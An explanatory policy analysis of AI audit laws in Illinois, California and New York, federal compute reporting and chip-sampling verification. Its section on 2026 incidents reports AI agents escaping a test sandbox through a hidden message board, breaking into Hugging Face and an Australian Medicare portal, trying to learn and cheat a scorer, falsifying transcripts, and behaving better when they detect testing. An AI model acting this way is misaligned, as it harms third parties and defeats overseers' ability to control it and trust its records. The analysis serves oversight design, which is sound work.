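Illinois will require yearly audits of AI developers instead of holding an audit power in reserve. From 2028, every large developer of frontier models (those trained with the most computing power) must undergo one, whether or not anyone suspects it of wrongdoing. The bill, SB 315, passed the state's House by 110 votes to 0 and its Senate by 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state law on the safety of large developers, after California's and New York's, and the first to require an independent audit.

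With an annual audit, the inspection probability, q, is 1, so developers know they will be inspected. Deterrence then depends on how much the auditor can find and what developers lose if the auditor finds something.

### What the Illinois auditor checks

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers of these models must undergo audits if they and their affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Whenever they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments.

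The auditor checks whether the developer has met these duties. The act lists ten topics for the framework but sets no minimum standard for any of them. An auditor can therefore report that a company skipped a test it had promised, but has no standard for judging whether the company should have promised a harder one. A developer that fears the audit can write a vaguer framework, although it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The audit also does not cover the duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours, which is in a different section of the act.

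The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the results. But the developer can hire a different auditor the next year, so an auditor that wants to keep its client may have a reason to report favorably. In a field experiment in India, described later, auditors reported more honestly when the plants they audited no longer chose and paid them. Illinois does not approve auditors, though the act requires them to have experience working with experts in frontier AI safety.

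The auditor may see "all materials reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer published under the act. This should help it catch a skipped test, because it can ask for the records behind a published summary. The act does not expressly mention interviewing engineers or testing the model, so an auditor might have to argue for either. The developer can also require the auditor to work on the developer's premises and restrict note-taking and copying.

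Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. If these officials ask for access to the report, the developer can still redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer is not allowed to redact a finding merely because it is embarrassing, but the officials who would enforce that limit may never see the redacted text.

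### The price of a false statement

The act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer follows its own framework. It exempts statements the developer made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the Attorney General can sue. The same limits apply to a developer that hires no auditor, so one that refused every year for five years might pay $13 million in total.

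These sums are tiny compared with the potential gains. In the running example, with a $50 million gain and a 50% chance of detection, even a guaranteed audit deters the developer only if getting caught would cost it more than $100 million. The first fine would be at most $1 million, so the other $99 million would have to come from lost customers, lawsuits or nervous investors. By comparison, if the developer had a 10% chance of facing a European evaluation each year, and the evaluation had a 50% chance of finding the violation, the expected fine would be up to $60 million.

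Illinois therefore has frequent inspections but a weak penalty, while the EU has a heavy penalty but may never inspect. The Illinois audit could still deter through publicity. A company that sells to banks and governments could plausibly lose $99 million, but only if the finding is not redacted and customers care about it.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes most of the same duties but requires no audit. Under the statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must disclose how much outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but it does not have to use any. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The penalty for a false statement is at most $1 million per violation, and again only the Attorney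 General can sue, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026). Amendments reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

In September 2026, California added two laws that prepare a market for AI auditors without requiring developers to use it. SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. Developers have one reason to volunteer, which is that in a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI model, the fact that an audit took place is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. This gives companies that are confident of passing a stronger incentive to volunteer than companies with something to hide.

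AB 1405 regulates the auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who sells audits of AI controls needed for compliance with state law must join a public registry from 2029. Auditors may not assess their own work or assign anyone who held a responsible job in the audited area within the past 12 months. Each report must list what the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in its access. Readers could then distinguish a thorough audit from one in which the developer withheld important records.

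An earlier version of AB 1405 also barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so they can apply as soon as they finish.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in March aligned it with California's law, after Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the original lacked "adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Large developers must file disclosure statements and pay for the law's administration (BillTrack50, 2026). They must also report serious incidents within 72 hours and send confidential summaries of their internal risk assessments every quarter (PolicyRisk, *New York S 8828*).

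The state can therefore demand reports, but the law does not require an independent check of them. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so regulation could add that requirement. The department already examines banks and insurers, so it has more experience with inspections than most agencies that now oversee AI.

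| Law | Who chooses and pays the auditor | Access | Penalty for false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Auditor sees necessary materials; state sees a redacted report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 53 | No audit | State receives summaries of internal risk assessments | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 | Developer, if it wants an assessment | No right of access | Verifier can lose its designation |
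| California AB 1405 | Law does not say | No right of access; auditor must report gaps | Auditor can lose its registration |
| New York RAISE Act | No audit | State receives incident reports and risk summaries | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for violations |

Illinois and California use training compute to decide which models their laws cover, but neither state requires developers to include the figure in their public reports. A developer near the threshold calculates its own total. If it wrongly arrives at 0.9 × 10^26 operations, just below the threshold, it avoids the Illinois audit that might have exposed the error.

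### Federal compute reporting

For a time, the federal government asked developers for information about their computing power. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 invoked the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. These companies had to describe their training plans, their protection of model weights and the results of their safety tests. Owners of computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

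Officials could have checked the two kinds of report against each other. A cluster at the reporting threshold, running at 40% of its peak, takes about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. A company that reported such a cluster but no large training run would have had to explain what the chips were doing. Officials could have made this comparison without a site visit, so it would have been an easy way to decide when to inspect.

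In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly and let officials send follow-up questions. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and the bureau never finalized the rule.

The government could legally check the reports, because Section 705 of the Defense Production Act allows the president to inspect a company's books, records and premises and to take sworn testimony. Yet the proposed rule relied on written questions and set out no programme of inspections. The maximum punishment for wilfully refusing to comply was a $10,000 fine or a year in prison. The fine would not have worried a large developer, though the prison term might have worried its executives. An audit right can also easily lose its purpose when the reporting duty it enforces rests on an executive order. Congress had granted the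 inspection power, but once a new president cancelled the reporting duty, there were no declarations left to inspect.

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would create a federal audit duty that does not depend on the president's support. Section 111 of the draft would require developers to disclose information about frontier models, and Section 112 would require a form of third-party audit, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

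The draft would give developers less freedom than Illinois does in choosing an auditor. Cybersecurity Dive reported that each large developer would have to hire a licensed verification organisation certified by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An auditor that approved everything could lose its licence, which would give it a reason to resist pressure from its client. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, also mentions court injunctions alongside civil penalties. An injunction could matter more than a fine to a rich company, which could pay the fine and carry on.

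The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. In June, ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reported that many observers did not expect the draft to get out of committee. Obernolte and Trahan later introduced the part with the audits and transparency reports as a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. If Congress passes an audit duty at least as strict as Illinois's, a procedure in the Illinois act could let developers comply through the federal audit alone.

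### Embedded evaluators and the White House Accord

Developers have also offered access that no law requires. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing third-party evaluators inside AI companies. The news agency ANI reported that month that Anthropic had committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised to match it. An evaluator who works inside a company for months can see a test being skipped, while an annual auditor has to reconstruct what happened from records. But the incidents of summer 2026 showed that there are limits to what anyone can learn by examining a model.

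On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". He said he would name someone to oversee it, but an overseer whose authority comes only from the accord could not compel a company to keep its auditor.

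Neither promise gives outsiders an enforceable right of access. A company can ask its evaluators to leave, though this would bring bad publicity, especially if its rivals kept theirs.

California's SB 53 offers an indirect way to make voluntary promises of access binding. It penalises a large developer that does not follow its own published framework, so if a company promised in its framework to host embedded evaluators, the state's Attorney General could enforce that promise. The company could still remove the promise later if it published the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. Outsiders could start to judge how serious a promise of access is by checking whether the developer has put it in its framework.

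### Who will do the audits?

*Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026), a newspaper column, argues that the Illinois law calls for a profession that does not yet exist. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have detailed standards of this kind, and an oversight board inspects the largest firms' work. AI auditors have neither, so two competent auditors could examine the same records and disagree about whether a developer had "substantially complied".

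The California Chamber of Commerce made a similar objection to AB 1405. Its representative, Laura Bennett, called the bill "premature" at a committee hearing and warned that a registry without clear standards would lead to poor audits and distrust, according to Citizen Portal. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, replied that businesses could not function without audited accounts and that registered auditors could build similar confidence in AI. Both arguments have merit, since standards usually develop through practice but early audits may reassure the public more than they should. The bill partly meets the Chamber's objection by requiring auditors to name the standards they use.

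Standards must also specify how certain an auditor has to be. Under American accountants' attestation standards, an examination requires enough evidence for a positive opinion, while a review establishes only that nothing the auditor saw suggested a serious problem. The Illinois act does not specify which it requires. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", from time-limited audits to continuous checking designed to withstand deception by the developer. If audit reports stated their level, customers could tell whether the auditor had looked for false records or assumed the records were genuine.

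### Trade secrets and security

Developers have good reasons to be careful about what auditors take away. Model weights are valuable to thieves, including foreign governments. A detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker, and a rival could learn a great deal from training records. To limit these risks, the Illinois act provides for on-site review, confidentiality rules and redactions, and it exempts auditors' working papers from public records requests if the state obtains them. Anthropic and OpenAI both backed the law, so they evidently found these protections acceptable, though the low fines and the freedom to choose their auditor may also have contributed to their support.

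Some of these protections make the audit less reliable. An auditor who cannot take notes will struggle to compare figures from documents seen a week apart, or to defend a critical finding that the developer disputes. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the documents that support their results for ten years, which would be hard to do under a ban on copying if one audit had to satisfy both states. A secure computer on the developer's premises would protect the secrets and preserve the evidence if the auditor could keep notes on it that the developer could not read or delete.

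### Annual, continuous or in reserve

With ten developers and the $2 million per inspection assumed earlier, annual audits would cost $20 million a year, compared with $2 million for a single evaluation under a reserve power. Developers pay for the audits under the Illinois system, so a shortage of public money cannot stop the audits. Embedded evaluators would probably cost even more because they stay all year.

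A developer knows when an annual audit is coming and can prepare for it. Preparation does little to hide a missed test that was due months earlier, provided that the developer cannot alter the records. It can do more to hide weak security, because a company can tighten access to its model weights the week before the auditor arrives. A surprise inspection under a reserve power would show the usual conditions. But annual audits also cover the time between visits, because next year's auditor can examine what happened after this year's audit. That auditor's findings may still come months after a model's release, whereas an embedded evaluator could object before the release.

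Auditors who return every year also learn where a company keeps its logs and which explanations to distrust, whereas the European Commission's evaluators might first see a developer's systems during an emergency. But familiarity brings a risk of capture, in which inspectors come to share the interests of the company they inspect. Embedded evaluators are most at risk because they work beside the developer's staff every day and, under a voluntary arrangement, need the developer's permission to stay. Rotating them would reduce the risk, but their replacements would have to relearn some of what they knew. Having someone other than the developer choose and pay the evaluators would reduce the risk more than rotation would.

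An annual audit would deter more if a public authority could follow it up. An auditor's report that a developer had withheld its test logs would be a good reason for an official inspection. But the Illinois act gives state officials no power of their own to enter a developer's premises or test its models, so the Attorney General might have to sue before seeing the logs.

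## What outsiders learned from the 2026 AI agent incidents

Two break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 give a rough measure of the information advantage, which is what a developer knows about its systems that an inspector does not. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. In June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website. In July, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not told the agents to do either. It had records of both break-ins, but at first nobody there knew what the records contained.

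### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July break-in began during ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It ran the test in a closed environment meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. The agents could fetch software packages from an internal store called Artifactory.

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI traced the first signs to May, when agents in training began leaving each other notes in Artifactory. By 26 May some had used a flaw in it to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed around then. After a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, responders found that agents in an ExploitGym run were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. After a second alert on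 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI has conceded that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

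On 8 July the agents set up a new message board and found another way onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four of its private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and announced a security incident three days later. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data.

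Two days later, an alert about agents inside OpenAI's own infrastructure started a new investigation. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials. OpenAI told the public the next day.

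### The break-in at the Medicare portal

The Australian case began when OpenAI asked an experimental internal model how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The answer should have come from published statistics, but at about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, the agent hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the time of the breach, and much of what followed, from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

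*Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that government systems failed to detect the intrusion. OpenAI did not notice it either until the Hugging Face affair prompted a review of older runs, which the company described as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Its security team had recorded the Medicare case by 12 August.

On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at its public address for reporting security flaws. Staff saw the email the following afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public on 24 September. OpenAI said it spent the time between August and September "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister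 says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

The email also contained a mistake. OpenAI's security team wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but on 29 September the company said that the model had accessed some, according to IT-Online and News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). OpenAI now listed four affected Australian bodies, and it later added a fifth, a wildfire history service in New South Wales, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*. The list could grow again, because OpenAI's chief strategy officer told a parliamentary hearing in October that the company was reviewing tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

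| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI knew | 20 July, after earlier warnings | By 12 August |
| Victim knew | By 13 July; of OpenAI's role on 20 July | 11 September |
| Public knew | 16 July; of OpenAI's role on 21 July | 24 September |
| Who brought it to light | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | OpenAI to the agency, the prime minister to the public |

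OpenAI had a record of the Medicare break-in for 54 days before anyone there recognised what it was. Its staff then knew about the break-in for another 29 days before telling Australia. A legal duty to report such incidents within a few days could have removed most of the second delay, but it would not have shortened the first.

### The outside investigation

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI invited two non-profit research groups to study the agents' behaviour: METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes in unusual detail what the investigators could and could not see.

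Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They agreed seven questions with the company, mostly about what the agents did and why. They spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers and read transcripts, which record an agent's reasoning and actions step by step. OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a narrower period starting on 7 July. This is close to what the investigators covered in practice, since virtually all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

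OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit it supplied 1,196, from a simpler search designed to find every agent that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped, and together they contained about 1,300 different transcripts. The investigators learned only on that visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work. If the inspection had ended after the two days originally planned, it might have given a badly distorted account.

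With the fuller data, Wijk and colleagues established that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could cheat on tasks that many of them had found to be impossible.

To test whether the data was complete, the investigators also took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. Inspectors could use the same method elsewhere, because if a transcript is missing, the agent's messages will have no matching transcript. But OpenAI had supplied both sets of records, so the method is better at catching an accidental omission than a coordinated one.

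#### What the investigators could not check

The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems. They also could not question the internal research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI assured them that the transcripts were unredacted, and they saw nothing to contradict this. But the agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators found only small, obvious trial alterations but could not rule out subtler ones.

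The investigators had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which made errors that took some time to catch. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators acknowledged that they might not have noticed if it had misled them.

The terms also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned fixes and whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern. The last exclusion mattered because OpenAI had recorded the Medicare case by 12 August, before the investigators returned to its offices on 15 August. The Medicare break-in had happened a week before the start of the period they were investigating, and their terms gave them no right to hear about it.

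OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published account except the broad scope and terms of the work, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators were allowed to state whether the company had removed anything important without acknowledgement, and they stated that it had not. Even an auditor who takes no fee can depend on the developer for the next invitation. The investigators disclosed that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of their drafting decisions, though they stood by their conclusions.

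One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that America's National Transportation Safety Board has after an accident, required by law if companies would not grant it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had itself called for broader investigations that would cover how training produced the behaviour, and had accepted that these could take weeks or months. Six days with more than a thousand unredacted transcripts was still generous access for an invited inquiry.

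### Would an inspector have found either incident?

Suppose a regulator had been entitled to inspect OpenAI and happened to do so in the summer of 2026, without any particular reason. Senior staff might have given it honest but wrong answers, because they did not know what the agents were doing. Testing OpenAI's public models would not have revealed much either, because the model that did most of the damage in July was unreleased and GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part without the filters that protect its public version.

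An inspector reading transcripts at random would almost certainly have missed the Medicare run. If OpenAI had stored only one billion runs, a random sample of 1,300 would have had about a 1 in 770,000 chance of including it.

A list of security alerts and the staff's decision on each would have been far more useful. From 27 June it would have shown that agents were using a software store as a message board and that the on-call staff had let the run continue. A competent inspector would have asked why, but would have had to arrive within two weeks to ask before the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. A single visit on a random day of the year has about a 4% chance of falling in that window. An annual auditor would have seen the alert eventually, but probably after the break-in.

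The published accounts of the Medicare case mention no alert at the time. An inspector could have searched the agents' outgoing traffic for government websites, though that idea might not have been as obvious in July as it is now. The case came to light after Hugging Face noticed an intruder and OpenAI recognised its own agents, then looked for other victims.

Hugging Face could raise the alarm because the break-in left traces on its own machines. A false safety declaration usually leaves no traces outside the company that made it. If a developer skips a test for dangerous biological knowledge and reports that it ran one, no other organization will find evidence of this in its server logs. The incidents therefore probably make false declarations look easier for inspectors to detect than they are.

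The incidents also complicate the deterrence condition, which assumes that a developer knows when it is breaking the rules. A fine could not have deterred OpenAI from a break-in that it neither intended nor noticed, though it might have pushed the company to monitor its agents more closely. A fine only for incidents the company knew about could instead discourage it from looking for them. OpenAI's search of old runs led to a parliamentary hearing and weeks of bad press. A regulator that wants such searches would do better to require them, and to punish concealment more heavily than the incidents they uncover.

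### Why access is not enough

Inspectors who are let in can have very different kinds of access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) calls access "black-box" when an auditor can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. With "white-box" access, the auditor can also examine the model's parameters and internal calculations, and retrain it. This allows stronger attacks on the model's safeguards and can bring out abilities it does not show in conversation. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to things such as the developer's code, training data, documentation and internal test results.

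The European Commission can demand something close to white-box access, while the Illinois auditor gets something close to outside-the-box access. METR and Redwood had a good deal of outside-the-box material but no access at all to the main model.

#### Models that recognise tests

Some models can tell when someone is testing them and may behave better as a result, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. An inspector's tests could then make a model look safer than it is, even if the developer is honest. *New GPT-5 Launch Exposes Australia's AI Safety Deficit* (EIN Presswire, 2025) reports that outside researchers found in August 2025 that GPT-5 often reasoned about the purpose of evaluations. This is weak evidence because the source is a campaign group's press release.

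The ExploitGym transcripts are better evidence. Many of the agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved a task, although OpenAI had not set up that check. At least 20% of the agents studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the record. The agents made little effort to hide their reasoning, so the investigators could read their plans in plain English. Inspectors cannot count on that with every model. White-box methods, which examine a model's internal calculations, may help when its stated reasoning is unreliable, but nobody can yet be sure of reading a model's intentions that way.

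#### Developers who choose what to show

A developer may have several versions of a model, with different training and safeguards. If it shows inspectors a cautious version, they may get correct results but learn little about the version its engineers use. To guard against this, inspectors could require the developer to record a digital fingerprint of the model's parameters when it runs a declared test. They could later check that fingerprint against the model they are shown. They would also need to record which filters and instructions were in place, because these can change a model's behaviour without changing its parameters.

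Logs raise the same difficulty. The first 285 transcripts OpenAI provided were relevant to the investigation, but a developer acting in bad faith could have stopped there without lying. There is no sign that OpenAI acted in bad faith, since it volunteered to bring the investigators back and gave them more. An inspector with legal powers should write the search terms itself and see how many records they return before the developer removes any.

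#### Too few people who can do it

Investigating one incident took three specialists and hours of help from OpenAI's researchers, and the account was published four weeks after the agreement. The European AI Office could assign three of its safety staff to one investigation, but it could not do this for ten developers at once and still read their ordinary paperwork. Using AI to read the logs speeds up the work but introduces the errors that Wijk and colleagues describe. An inspectorate would also have to decide whether to trust a model made by the company it is inspecting.

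#### A number that nobody could fix

Honest parties with good access can still fail to agree on a figure. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 it published a measurement for GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. Counting cheating as failure gives the lowest figure and counting it as success gives the highest. METR did not regard the measurement as robust.

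The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, even though nobody lied. If a developer declared a time horizon of 11 hours and an inspector later calculated 270 hours, the inspector could not call the declaration false unless the rules had specified in advance how to score cheating.

### Claims that records can check

Inspectors will be much better at checking claims about procedure, such as "We ran this test on this version of the model on 3 March", than some other declarations. If that claim is true, there should be a job log, a results file, a charge for computing time and several people who remember the work. The same goes for a claim that a safeguard was on or off. A developer that invents a test has to forge all these records consistently, and a careful inspector can expose the invention by finding one that doesn't fit.

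A declaration that "the risk of serious misuse is low" is a judgement, and two experts can read the same results and disagree about it. To show that the declaration was false, an inspector would have to prove that the developer did not believe it or had no reasonable basis for it. The good-faith exemption in the Illinois act has this effect.

The difference greatly affects how often an authority must inspect. In the running example, the authority needs to inspect only 5.2% of declarations if the detection probability, d, is 0.8, as it might be for a false claim about procedure. If d is 0.05, as it might be for a dishonest judgement, the authority has to inspect 83%. Both values of d are guesses, but the real gap is probably wide too.

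Regulators can let inspectors check part of a judgement from records by requiring a developer to write down, before a test, which result would count as dangerous and how it would respond. After the test, inspectors only have to compare the result with the threshold. They would still have to judge whether the threshold was sensible, but they could do that once, in advance, with outside experts and no deadline.

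Inspectors can also check how a developer reached a judgement. People can disagree about whether the on-call staff were right to let the ExploitGym run continue on 27 June, but records can show who gave the advice, what they had seen and whether anyone senior read it. Inspectors should also ask which files OpenAI reviewed before stating that it had found "no evidence" that its model accessed Australian credentials, since that statement could be true even if the review was cursory.

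#### Would someone talk?

Those more hopeful about audit rights can reply that lying about procedures is risky even when there are few inspectors. Large developers keep detailed logs for their own engineering work, and these could contradict a false account. Staff interviewed separately would all have to repeat that account, and any of them may later leave on bad terms.

Suppose 20 people know that a developer declared a test that never took place, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 18%. If the authority follows up half of such reports, and inspections confirm the violation in half of those cases, the developer has a 4.5% chance of getting caught. In the running example, that is just enough to deter the developer without any random inspections.

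The reply is strong against a deliberate lie that many people must help to tell, but it weakens quickly as fewer people know the secret. If only five know, the chance that someone reports it falls to 4.9% and the company's chance of getting caught falls to about 1.2%. The calculation also assumes that each employee decides independently whether to report, but colleagues who share a fear of losing their jobs may all stay silent.

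Employees also have to recognise that something is wrong. Some OpenAI staff had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet by late May, but the published accounts contain no record of a warning to anyone outside the company before the break-in at Hugging Face. The staff may well have thought of it as an engineering problem. Similarly, an engineer who believes a safety test was too easy has a professional disagreement to report, and her managers can answer it with a reasonable-sounding memo.

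## Checking compute declarations by sampling chips

Training compute is work done by physical chips, so inspectors could in principle check a developer's declared figure against the chips as well as the developer's paperwork. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) explains how they might do this by examining a small random sample of chips. The proposal covers specialised data-centre chips, such as Nvidia's H100, but not ordinary computers.

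### From a chip's memory to a training record

In Shavit's design, each chip runs built-in software that its owner cannot replace without leaving traces. At random moments, the software pauses the chip and takes a snapshot of whatever part of the model's weights is in the chip's memory. If the timing were predictable, a developer could load harmless weights just before each snapshot. The developer stores the snapshot, and the chip keeps a hash of it, a short code that practically no other data would produce.

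For every training run, the developer also keeps a record of the settings, the training data in order, and copies of the whole model saved along the way. When inspectors find a hash on a chip, the developer must produce the matching snapshot and the record of the run behind it. Inspectors then repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the run. They start from one saved copy, feed in the recorded data and check that the result is close to the next saved copy. They would work on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, so the developer's data and model stay secret. If the record is genuine, inspectors can use it to work out how much compute the run used.

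To choose chips at random, inspectors need a register of who owns each one. The register would list every chip when it leaves the factory and record each resale until the chip is scrapped. Fewer than two dozen factories could make suitable chips in 2023. Inspectors either visit a chip or have the developer send it to a neutral site. They read its hashes, look for tampering and check the serial number to confirm that the developer still has the chip registered to it.

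A developer hiding a training run could refuse to cooperate, but Shavit would treat refusal as a sign of guilt, as financial auditors do. It would do better to forge the record of a permitted run that seems to end in the same weights. Shavit leaves open whether inspectors could reliably detect this. Researchers have already fooled earlier checks of this kind, known as "proof of learning", which were meant to show who had trained a model. A developer hiding a run has an advantage over those researchers because it has the true record to work from and may be willing to use more computing power on the forgery than it used on the run. But it has to commit to its record before it knows which tests the inspectors will apply.

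Engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies this design needs, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed. However, Nvidia and other chip designers have built or announced "Confidential Computing", which lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither shows the other. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot to test an Anthropic model confidentially. Open-source software can also produce a signed certificate of the code and data behind a model. But a developer can choose not to create a certificate for a run it wants to hide, which is the problem Shavit's random snapshots are meant to solve.

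### How many chips to inspect

Shavit calculates the number of chips, s, that inspectors must sample in each monitoring period:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − (H ÷ (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × T_m)))] × (T_m ÷ T)

The letters s and f do not have their earlier meanings here. The other symbols are as follows:

- p is the chance of catching the run that the inspectors want to achieve.
- H is the size of the run in FLOP.
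- a is the number of FLOP that one chip can perform in a day.
- T is the length of the run in days.
- C is the number of chips the developer owns.
- f is the average number of snapshots a chip takes per day.
- T_m is the length of a monitoring period in days.
- e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718.

The run occupies H ÷ (a × T) chips, and dividing that number by C gives the chance that a randomly chosen chip is one of them. The expression containing f is the chance that a chip in the run has taken at least one snapshot. The logarithms convert these two chances into the number of random draws that inspectors need, and T_m ÷ T spreads the draws over the run.

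Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s and spreads a training run of about 10^25 FLOP, the EU's notification threshold, over a year. An H100 can perform about 8.6 × 10^19 operations a day, so the run keeps 314 chips busy all year. If chips take a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those 314 will have taken at least one within a month. A chip sampled at random then has a 0.3% chance of exposing the run. Inspectors need about 770 samples a year for a 90% chance of catching it. With 77 samples, their chance is about 21%.

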